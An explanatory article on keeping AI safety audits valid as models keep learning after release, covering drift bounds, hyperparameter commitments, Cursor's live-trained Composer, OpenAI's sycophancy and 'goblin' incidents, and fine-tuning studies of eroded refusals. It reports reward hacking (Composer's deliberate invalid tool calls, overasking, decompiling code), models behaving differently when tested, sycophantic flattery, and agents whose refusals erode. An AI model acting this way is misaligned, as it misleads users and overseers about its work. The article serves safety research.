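# AI models that keep learning after an audit: limits on the rate of change and commitments to learning settings

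## What an audit of a checkpoint covers, and what later learning can change

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI model's release, from whatever the model encounters in use. Most safety testing assumes that the public will use the same model the testers examined. If a model keeps learning, that assumption gets weaker with every update, and researchers have begun to look for ways to keep old test results useful. Two candidates are limits on how far or how fast a model may change, and binding commitments by the developer to the settings that govern its learning.

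A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start as random values. In training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far the output is from the wanted output, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that what the model knows at any moment is therefore a snapshot of its weights. A checkpoint is such a snapshot, with all the weights saved to disk.

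An audit is an attempt to find out how one checkpoint behaves. Testers run it through benchmarks (fixed, scored sets of tasks) and red-teaming, in which people or programs try hard to provoke harmful behaviour. Some methods examine a checkpoint without prompting it. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a procedure that compares the weights of an unknown checkpoint with those of a trusted one to look for traces of harmful training. Developers usually publish their test results in a model card, which Chan compares to a nutrition label in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk on how continual learning would affect AI safety. The tested checkpoint is called the audited checkpoint, and the time or number of updates until the next audited checkpoint is the audit interval.

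### The update rule

Learning after release fits into one line:

new weights = old weights + U(old weights, data; hyperparameters)

or, with θ for the weights, D for the data, h for the hyperparameters and t counting the updates,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + U(\theta_t, D_t; h)$$

Here θ₀ is the audited checkpoint, and U is the learning procedure, the code the developer writes to turn experience into a change of weights. In the simplest case, U computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would most reduce the error on the new data, then moves the weights a short step in that direction.

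The hyperparameters h are the settings of that procedure: the learning rate (how large each step is), the number of steps, the clipping limit (a cap on the size of any one step), and the list of weights that may change at all. The developer chooses these too, and can change them at any time without anyone outside the company noticing. Together, U and h largely determine the model's plasticity, meaning how readily its weights and behaviour change in response to new data.

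The data D come mostly from people other than the developer. Users type requests, accept or reject answers, and complain, while websites and software tools send back results. A developer can filter these data and decide how to score them but does not write them, and some of the users may be attackers. U also depends on the old weights, so the same conversation will change an already updated model differently from the audited one. And since the model's answers influence what users say next, each update affects the data for the next one.

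An audit of a checkpoint covers only the weights at that point, θ₀. Later weights also depend on the update procedure U, its settings h and the training data D, which the audit does not cover. Nobody can fix D in advance, so anyone who wants to keep the audit relevant has to constrain the procedure and its settings or measure the resulting weights.

### Where a system keeps what it learns

Experience can change how an AI system behaves without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system by its internal state, which includes its past inputs, memories and weights, and sorts systems by which part of that state changes. A frozen system's state is constant, so the same question draws on the same spread of possible answers, whoever asks and whenever. With in-context learning, information builds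 up over the turns of one conversation, affects later answers and disappears when the session ends. A storage-based system also writes to an external store, such as a notes file or a database, and reads from it in later sessions, but its weights don't change. In a parameter-based system, the weights themselves change and the changes persist. A single product can combine several of these. The scheme leaves out one-off fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) and ordinary new versions, because a person decides on each of those changes.

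Learning in context and learning through a store are both widely used. When Claude appears to remember a user, it is looking up text in a separate database. Transformer reports that a frontier model's weights stay frozen after release. Changing weights during use is still mostly confined to research. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module that rewrites its own weights when it encounters surprising input, and keeps the main model fixed. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and improved by at most 6.6 percentage points on maths problems it had not seen. Each session started from the original weights, so nothing accumulated, and the newspaper found no independent replication. One commercial exception is Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which updates its coding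 model Composer from user feedback as often as every five hours.

A coding assistant trained in January, with its weights then frozen, does not know the software libraries released in March, and it repeats mistakes that its user has corrected many times. The benefits of continual learning that Chan lists are cumulative learning, personalisation, adaptation to a changing world, not having to relearn the same lesson in every session, and not having to retrain from scratch. Outside language models, *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations, and found cost indicators more than 40% lower than with the alternatives. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that systems trained by reward should never stop adapting once they are in use.

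Catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, has held back weight changes. One common workaround is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small matrix product that is added to them. It works well for small changes but poorly for large new skills.

### How an evaluation goes out of date

Forgetting is also a safety problem, because whatever makes a model refuse a harmful request is stored in the same weights as everything else. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay by Fazl Barez from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases its argument on this point. A government safety institute tests model M and reports on it before M is released to the public. The report is useful because the released model is the one the institute tested. If M learns in use, it becomes M′,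 then M″, and the report describes a model that nobody is running any more.

The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then updates its weights from user reactions for six months. It learns from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons, and becomes better at exploiting them than the capability test recorded. When it refuses some requests, users push back, and most of them turn out to be legitimate, so it becomes less willing to refuse. It may also learn to recognize formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere. All three changes can happen without an attacker. If harm follows, it is hard to say whether the original training or the later learning caused it, and no single update clearly makes CodeBot a new version that needs a new test.

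CodeBot is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence for the erosion. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two open models, each with 7 billion weights, trained themselves for 200 steps on coding problems they had written. In safety tests every 10 steps, the share of safe responses trended downward, though nobody had put harmful examples into the training. These models were small, had little of the safety training that a commercial chatbot gets, and learned from their own exercises rather than from customers. The result makes CodeBot's slide plausible but doesn't show how fast a commercial product would slide.

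*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post from a sequence on the forum LessWrong, discusses a deeper change, in what a model is disposed to pursue. Before release, a company can choose its training material carefully. Afterwards, the training signal is in effect success at whatever job the customer has assigned. The post compares this to the way people whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time. A model's values could also change through value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, much as a person may move from everyday morality to strict utilitarianism. Conflicts between goals might trigger this, and an agent with lasting memory would keep the conclusions. Values could also spread from one running copy of a model to others through shared memories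 or shared weight updates. Experiments like the one above give some support to the argument about incentives. Value systematization is much more speculative, and the post notes that several other researchers disagree about whether agents would reflect on their goals in this way.

Auditing more often would be expensive. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which produces 720,000 new checkpoints a day. A test that is run repeatedly may also become part of what the model learns from, and it then measures how well the model has adapted to the test. But infrequent audits can miss failures. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested image-recognition networks after every update and found catastrophic drops in performance just after a change of task. An audit that fell between two such drops would record neither. Average scores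 can also hide failures. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which overall accuracy concealed the loss of answers that the model used to get right.

### Notes in text, or changes in weights

The LessWrong post distinguishes two properties of updates. Updates are bounded if they cannot move the system arbitrarily far from its audited checkpoint, and legible if a person can read what the system has learned. Both properties are matters of degree. Nearly all the dangers in the post are much worse when updates are unbounded and inscrutable (not legible), as unrestricted weight changes roughly are.

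The case for keeping what a system learns in readable text is that people can inspect and undo it. A reviewer can read the notes, and a filter can check what the agent retained, which is more useful than checking everything it saw. Someone can delete a harmful note, and if the system has strayed too far, its operator can restore the audited checkpoint by removing the memory. By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likens removing a harmful pattern from weights to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

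But storing what a model learns as text does not by itself preserve an audit result. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of software problems for three rounds and distil its experience into written strategies. When they then asked it for harmful code with those strategies in its context, its refusal rate was 54.4%, down from 99.4% before, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights did not change, so any measure of drift (distance from the audited checkpoint) based only on weights would have been zero. This was one agent on one benchmark, but it shows that a limit on change has to cover behaviour as well as weights.

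Reviewers can miss problems even in notes they can read. In the same paper, the researchers wrote short work histories by hand, such as a customer-service record in which refunds had earned good feedback, and gave them to leading models as memories. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then did what had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. A reviewer could read every line of such a history and find nothing wrong. The effect is still simple to undo, because deleting the notes returns the agent to its original state.

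Learning through text instead of weight updates gives up some capability, though how much is in dispute. The LessWrong post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who holds that open-ended learning, the kind that invents new fields, cannot happen through text in a context window and would need weight updates. The post suggests that bounded and legible updates may be enough for most on-the-job learning. Experiments on plain facts point to a mixture of weight updates and stored text. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that trains invented news events into a model's weights. With Google's Gemma 3, it reached 79.07% correct answers, against 53.73% for a competing method, but looking things up in an external database still worked better for exact figures, such as the wind speed of a hurricane.

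An agent whose whole experience sits in a few files is also a security risk, because it is easy to copy and could reproduce itself, if it wanted to, without stealing any weights. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the opening post of the sequence, warns that agents restricted to text might also lose out to competitors without the restriction. The later post considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will offer unbounded, opaque learners to the general public, and more plausible that they will keep them in-house and release tested snapshots. That would protect customers from untested updates, but the companies would still be using the least examined models internally.

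### Testing the path

If testers cannot examine every checkpoint, they might study how a learning system's behaviour tends to change, an approach that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose and call trajectory-centred evaluation. Before release, evaluators would put the system through many long artificial histories in a sandbox. These could be scripted sequences, simulated users who react to its answers, or tasks that it picks for itself. At regular intervals, evaluators would switch the learning off, run ordinary capability and safety tests, and switch it on again. They would use the records to estimate how often normal use leads to unsafe behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it. They would also use them to train a monitor that forecasts the system's later behaviour from its present state and upcoming inputs.

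The paper that makes this proposal also raises two serious objections to it. First, forecasting assumes that small differences stay small. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially, which is why nobody can predict the weather a month ahead even with the right equations. Second, the system may have several attractors, regions of behaviour towards which its learning settles. A single bad run would prove that a harmful region exists, but no number of harmless runs can rule out one that only a rare sequence of inputs would reach.

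Whether real systems are like this is an open empirical question, and developers can partly influence the answer. They could prefer contractive update rules, under which similar states move closer together as learning proceeds. They could also stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point to which forecasts are reliable, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when predictions start to fail. However the mathematics turns out, sandbox results carry over to the released system only if that system learns by the same U at the same h. Doubling the learning rate after the evaluation breaks this condition, even if θ₀ is unchanged.

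### Bounds and commitments

The Oxford essay ends its policy discussion with four possible responses:

- Drift bounds would require the model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation if it goes too far.
- Update logging would oblige developers to record what the model learned in use, so that investigators can trace a change afterwards.
- Compartmentalisation would separate stable components, which carry the safety behaviour, from plastic ones that learn.
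- Continuous certification would replace one-time approval with ongoing monitoring that regulators can see.

None of them is fully developed, as the essay acknowledges. Compartmentalisation looks the hardest, because today's networks aren't divided into compartments. The essay expresses the hope that tools for reading a network's internals might one day be used to check, after every batch of updates, whether the mechanism behind refusals is still there, but existing tools describe fixed models.

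"Drift bound" can mean two things. A rate bound limits how much the model may change in one update or in a given time. An anchored bound limits its total distance from the audited checkpoint, however many updates there have been. A model updated every five hours goes through 144 updates in thirty days. If each update moves it by the permitted maximum in the same direction, it ends up 144 times that maximum away from the audited checkpoint without breaking the rate bound. An anchored bound prevents this, but a model that has reached the limit can't learn anything that would move it further away until someone audits it again and moves the anchor.

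Evaluations also compare a new version either with a recent one or with a fixed original. In the routine that *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes, a version that passes can become the reference for the next comparison, so small, tolerable losses could add up without showing in any single comparison. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, scores every update against the first planner the developers deployed. Either kind of limit also needs a measure of change. Distance between weights is easy to compute but can miss the change that matters, as it does for the coding agent with its written strategies. Distance between outputs is closer to what people care about, but it depends on which inputs the testers try.

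A bound set through the hyperparameters holds only while the developer leaves them unchanged, so the developer can publish a commitment to their values. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a value without revealing it and lets others check it later. It can be made with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a short string. Changing one digit of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Researchers already use SHA-256 for checkpoints. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), every checkpoint that the team promotes has a SHA-256 record.

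To commit to learning settings, the developer would write the learning rate, the clipping limit and the other settings into a file, add a long random number so that outsiders cannot find the contents by trying likely values, and publish the file's fingerprint. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the developer had fixed those settings by the publication date, but not that it used them to train the model. Showing that would take a proof of training, which is a record that lets an outsider check the training run.

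## Cursor's Composer: a coding model updated from user feedback every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor in which an AI agent reads a programmer's files, changes them and runs commands. Composer, one of the models behind the agent, is Cursor's own, and in early 2026 the company was updating Composer's weights based on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post on the company's blog by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

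Before release, Composer practises in simulated coding environments. Simulating a programmer's computer is fairly easy, but simulating the programmer is hard, and any error in the simulation ends up in the training. Training on live use avoids this error because the users are real. Cursor tried the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, before applying it to Composer.

### One turn of the loop

The loop starts with a checkpoint that is already serving customers. Software in the editor records what they do with the model's output, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these sessions. A data pipeline turns these reactions into rewards, and a training program uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its evaluation suites to check for unexpected regressions. If there are no significant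 ones, the new version goes live and the next round of collection starts. The whole process takes about five hours.

Cursor has not published the exact update rule for the live loop. For its simulated training, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy gradient, a family of methods whose simplest form is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

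Here x is a request, y is what the model did in response, π is the probability that the model with weights θ does y, R is the reward, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. Training makes attempts that score above the baseline more likely and attempts below it less likely. In a simulation, the developer can run the same request many times and compare the attempts. With live users, the model makes only one attempt per request, so the signal is much noisier, and Jackson and colleagues say the loop needs large batches of data to make any progress.

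The cycle is short mainly because Cursor also wants each batch to come from the model being trained, or one very close to it. Training on an older model's sessions would be harder and would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said that the live updates require "very large steps". He may have meant large batches more than large changes to the weights, and the difference matters for setting a limit on the rate of change. He also said that Cursor was shortening the update cycle for stability while it worked out the right hyperparameters, and expected to lengthen it later. So the adaptation hyperparameters were still changing while customers used the resulting models, and a sandbox forecast made under the earlier settings would no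 longer have applied.

Cursor's method of distributing new weights would be useful to an auditor. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, and copying all of them to distant data centres after every training step would be slow. Cursor sends only the differences from the previous version, which compress to a few gigabytes, and the receiving computers rebuild the new weights exactly. Cassano said that the live loop uses the same technology. If Cursor kept these files, an auditor could use them to trace every change to the weights and reconstruct any version that customers had used.

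Cursor measured the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups of users. Cursor reported that agent edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (waiting time) fell by 10.3%. The post does not give the number of users, the length of the test, the margin of error or the number of updates between the versions.

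### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands with which the model reads a file or runs a program. Cursor had been discarding every example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward for failing. The post describes these calls as deliberate, but the formula above can explain them without any intention. On a hard task, most valid attempts score below the baseline, so training makes them less likely. Because probabilities add up to one, something else must become more likely. Training didn't make invalid calls less likely, because the examples containing them had been discarded. Cursor doesn't say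 in the post how it noticed the problem, but it fixed it by keeping the invalid calls in the data and counting them as failures.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so a bad edit lowered the reward but a clarifying question did not. Suppose, for illustration, that a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. If an edit has probability p of being good, its expected reward is 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. The model then does better by asking a question, even if the request was clear. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise excessive asking. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, but did not publish the new formula.

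This second hack also makes the A/B results harder to interpret. If a model edits only when it is fairly confident, a larger share of its edits will survive, even if it does less of the work. The post does not say whether the test came before or after the repair, so the 2.28% gain could be partly due to this effect.

Both faults lay in the reward function, which is part of the learning procedure U but separate from the learning rate and the clipping limit. A developer could commit to every numerical setting and still change what the model is trained to do by editing the reward. A useful commitment would therefore have to cover the reward code and the rules for discarding data. It would also have to allow repairs, since Cursor fixed both hacks by changing that code and those rules, while requiring the developer to publish a new fingerprint each time. Fingerprints would suit Cursor in one respect,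 because they would not reveal the reward code. When the podcast's host asked Cassano about Composer 2's reward signal, he declined to answer.

### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every stage from data collection to reward calculation can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes the cheating. Real users have work to finish and complain when the model doesn't do it, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report.

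Cassano said that Composer can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and that, when it does, it tries tricks it has learned will earn reward in simulations. He gave no measurements, but if he is right, some cheating happens only in simulations, and live training would avoid it.

Simulated training can also have an outside check. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes hacks from the simulated training of a later version. In one exercise, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a codebase. In one case it found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered its format to recover a deleted function's signature, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring tools, with no user involved. Monitoring also exposed the clarifying questions in the live loop, and the post about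 that loop mentions no user complaint in either of its two cases.

The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as the post itself states. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough for a programmer to see that code crashes or that the agent has misunderstood the request. But a security hole in code that otherwise works may stay hidden for months, while the edit remains in the codebase and counts as a success under Cursor's own metric. Problems with maintaining the code can take just as long to appear. Other harms fall on people who never use Cursor, such as customers whose data a careless program exposes. And a user who asks for help attacking someone else's computer will be pleased to get it, so the reward favours compliance.

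The reactions also come only from people who keep using the product. Cassano said a model must already be good before live training can start, because people who don't want to use it give no feedback.

The evaluation suites could catch some of the problems users miss. The main one, CursorBench, uses tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions and scores correctness, code quality and efficiency. Cursor also lists tests for ambiguous requests, instruction-following, unwanted editing, code quality and interruptions, but none for security flaws or for refusing harmful requests. The company may run such tests without publishing them, but nothing public shows that it would hold back an update that made Composer stop refusing harmful requests.

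Cursor also regularly replaces the tasks in CursorBench as its users' work changes. This keeps the benchmark relevant, but scores from different editions are not comparable. To measure drift from an old checkpoint, someone has to rerun that checkpoint on the new tasks, as Cursor did for Composer 1 and 1.5 when it released Composer 2.

### How many checkpoints an audit misses

If Cursor released a checkpoint every five hours, it would release 4.8 a day, about 34 a week and about 437 in a 91-day quarter. These are upper limits, because Cursor says in its post "as often as" every five hours and does not release versions that fail its evaluations. A quarterly audit would examine one of these checkpoints. If the audit took two weeks, Cursor could have released up to 67 newer versions by the time the auditor reported.

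At this pace, losses too small to show between neighbouring versions could add up quickly. Suppose each update cut the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests by 0.1% of its current value. A test with a few hundred prompts would not detect so small a change, but after 437 updates the refusal rate would be about 65% of its original value (0.999^437). Real losses would be less regular, and some updates might reverse others, but this possibility is one reason researchers are interested in statistical tests that control the error over a whole series of updates.

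Cursor's plans could make auditing easier in one way and harder in another. As agents take on longer tasks, users will return every few hours or less often, and judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Feedback would be clearer but less frequent, so there would be fewer checkpoints to audit. But Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would be a step towards Chan's scenario of a separate model for every company. Auditors would learn little about one organisation's version from auditing another's.

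It is unclear whether the loop is still running. Cursor released Composer 1.5, the version in the A/B test, on 9 February 2026, according to its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). Daily Dose of Data Science dates the post about the loop to March. The technical report on Composer 2, also from March, describes simulated training. A few weeks after Composer 2 launched, Cassano said in the podcast that Cursor was still doing real-time RL and shipping a new version every few hours, but he did not say which Composer model he meant. The announcement of Composer 2.5 does not mention the loop.

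In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had trained alongside Cursor, and handyai (2026) wrote in the newsletter *Model Drop* that the Composer line appeared to be dead. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX acquired Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November. Public evidence for the loop ends in spring 2026. The company may have since stopped it, or moved it to another model, without saying so. Customers cannot tell from these announcements whether the weights behind the product still change every few hours.

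### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published accounts of two ChatGPT updates that introduced behaviour the company did not want. Its staff decided on each release, so neither case is continual learning in the strict sense. But user reactions were part of the training in the first case, and both updates went through more review than a five-hour cycle allows.

The first was an update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users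 sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before release did not stop it. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results, and it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave, has a whole section on the subject.

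This is hard to reconcile with the idea that real users expose cheating, because the users in the A/B test were the ones being flattered, and their approval counted in favour of release. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. So users did help to expose the fault, but only after the update had reached everybody, and through feedback of a kind that the A/B metrics had not captured. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, says that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Composer's rewards are even shorter-term, arriving within the hour.

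OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday to reduce the damage, and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was simple in principle because there was one bad update and one good version before it. At Cursor's maximum rate, about 14 more checkpoints could have gone out in the three days between the start of the rollout and the diagnosis. Each would have descended from the faulty one and learned from reactions to it. Restoring the last good checkpoint would still work, but the developer would first have to identify it, and would then lose everything useful learned since.

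OpenAI has since said that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, can block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and promised to give more weight to testers who try a model by hand. Hand testing would be difficult to repeat for a model that is updated every five hours, or about 34 times a week.

### Goblins

The second case was harmless, which may be why OpenAI described it in such detail. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI investigated and was not especially alarmed. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and the company investigated again.

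Most of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which is about 78 times the rate per response of everything else. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style, and the reward unintentionally favored mentions of goblins too. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI's researchers examined, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same tasks without them.

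The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread to responses without them. During training, mentions without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them, though from a lower level. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this an example of propensity cross-contamination, in which changing one disposition alters another that seems unrelated. They discuss it alongside emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.

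A second mechanism probably reinforced the first. OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples in later training. Once rewarded answers contained goblins, some of the examples did too, and training on them made the word still more likely. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A limit on change measured from an old checkpoint doesn't apply to a successor that a developer trains from scratch, but the successor can still pick up the old model's habits from its text.

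A limit on the overall change in outputs would probably have missed the goblins as well, because the distribution of outputs hardly changes when a very rare word becomes two or three times as common. OpenAI notes that the habit never caused a failed evaluation or a sudden jump in a training measurement. People found it because the word is funny and easy to search for. An equally rare habit that did real harm, such as an occasional insecure default in generated code, would not catch readers' attention in the same way or be as easy to search for.

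OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words from its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Employees noticed this immediately when they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins. The instruction does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI has published a command that removes it.

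## Fine-tuning experiments: eroded refusals, emergent misalignment and dormant circuits

Most harmful changes would be harder to spot than the goblins, so researchers study them by deliberately fine-tuning a model and testing it before, during and after.

A circuit is a group of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable function, such as turning the recognition of a dangerous request into a refusal. An audit can miss a harmful circuit in three ways:

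- The circuit forms after the audit.
- The circuit exists at the audit but is inactive, and later learning switches it on.
- The circuit forms and disappears again between two audits.

Behavioural tests cannot distinguish a new circuit from a newly activated one, because in both cases the audited checkpoint behaves well and a later checkpoint does not. The difference still matters to an auditor, because a thorough search of the audited checkpoint could in principle find an inactive circuit but not one that forms later. Any of these changes would be harder to detect in a model that recognised tests and deliberately behaved well in them. Most of the experiments below measure models' answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about circuits.

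### Refusals that harmless training wears away

The best-documented change is the loss of a safeguard. A chatbot often has the knowledge to answer a dangerous request, but safety training has taught it to refuse. If later learning weakens the refusal, users gain access to an ability the model already had at the audit, even if no new harmful circuit forms.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, investigated which training examples do this damage. They took three open models that already refused most harmful requests: Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights), LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). They fine-tuned each model on four ordinary, harmless datasets in turn: Dolly (general instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics), MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension). To measure safety, they gave the models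 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and used a separate model to classify the answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests that got an unsafe answer.

To find the damaging examples, the researchers computed a gradient for each one. The gradient shows how the error on that example changes with every weight, and its length,

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i; \theta_0) \rVert$$

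measures how hard example i pulls on the weights. Here L is the error when the model should answer request x with y. In a first test on Dolly alone, they trained on 3,000 examples chosen in three different ways. Qwen2.5 started with an attack success rate of 2.1%. It rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% after a random choice, and to 5.8% after training on examples near the median. LLaMA-3.1 started at 3.2% and reached 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%.

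The examples with the largest gradients were harmless. Many were classification tasks or questions with a short factual answer, and their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. A chatbot trained to answer at length assigns a low probability to a one-word reply, so the error is large. Someone screening the training data for harmful material would have had no reason to remove these examples.

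Bach and colleagues suggest that large-gradient examples pull a model back towards its state before safety training. They tested this using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution over outputs differs from another. Qwen2.5 ended up somewhat closer to the version without safety training after training on large-gradient examples than after training on median ones (0.14 against 0.18), and further from the safety-trained version (0.25 against 0.17). LLaMA-3.1 showed the same pattern. The researchers also looked for the pull in the direction of individual gradients, but found only modest correlations, and only in the last layer. The results are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it.

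Their remedy is to train on only the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the full sequence of datasets, averaged over the training stages and three runs with different random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training).

| Method | Qwen2.5 | LLaMA-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
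| Random 20% of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty towards the safety-trained model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC (penalty on changing weights that matter for earlier tasks) | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA (each task trained in separate directions) | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| 20% of examples nearest the median gradient | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Selection helped most on Qwen2.5. On LLaMA-3.1, a random choice of the same size achieved about half of the improvement, so part of the benefit there came from training on less data. The LLaMA-3.1 results also had a standard deviation of 17.3 points around the 18.3% average. Bach and colleagues attribute this wide variation to differences between the training stages. The ranking held in other tests on that model, including two other orders of the datasets and a second benchmark of harmful requests, where selection cut the attack success rate from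 27.8% to 5.0%. Selection increases training time by 51% because it requires computing a separate gradient for every candidate example. Choosing the smallest gradients instead of the median ones protected refusals even better, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Two of the methods that did poorly resemble the limits on change that would keep an audit relevant. Gradient clipping caps the size of the gradient before each update. Ordinary fine-tuning in this study already used a cap of 1.0, and tightening it to 0.5 lowered the attack success rate against Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 31.2%. A cap of 0.1 did slightly worse, at 32.4%. The KL penalty, which discourages outputs that differ from the safety-trained model's, also barely helped.

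These results are weaker evidence against bounds than they look. The experiments used AdamW, a standard optimizer that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If clipping shrinks all gradients by the same factor, AdamW largely undoes the shrinkage, so capping the gradients did not firmly cap how far the weights moved. The new task can also outweigh a penalty, whereas an anchored bound would reject an update that went too far. The study does show that committing to a clipping limit would not be enough to protect refusals. The choice of training examples mattered more, at least for these models.

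The geometry of refusals may make erosion hard to see coming. Bach and colleagues build on work by Peng and colleagues from 2024, which describes safety as a basin. If S is the attack success rate and d a random direction in the space of weights, one can plot

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha d)$$

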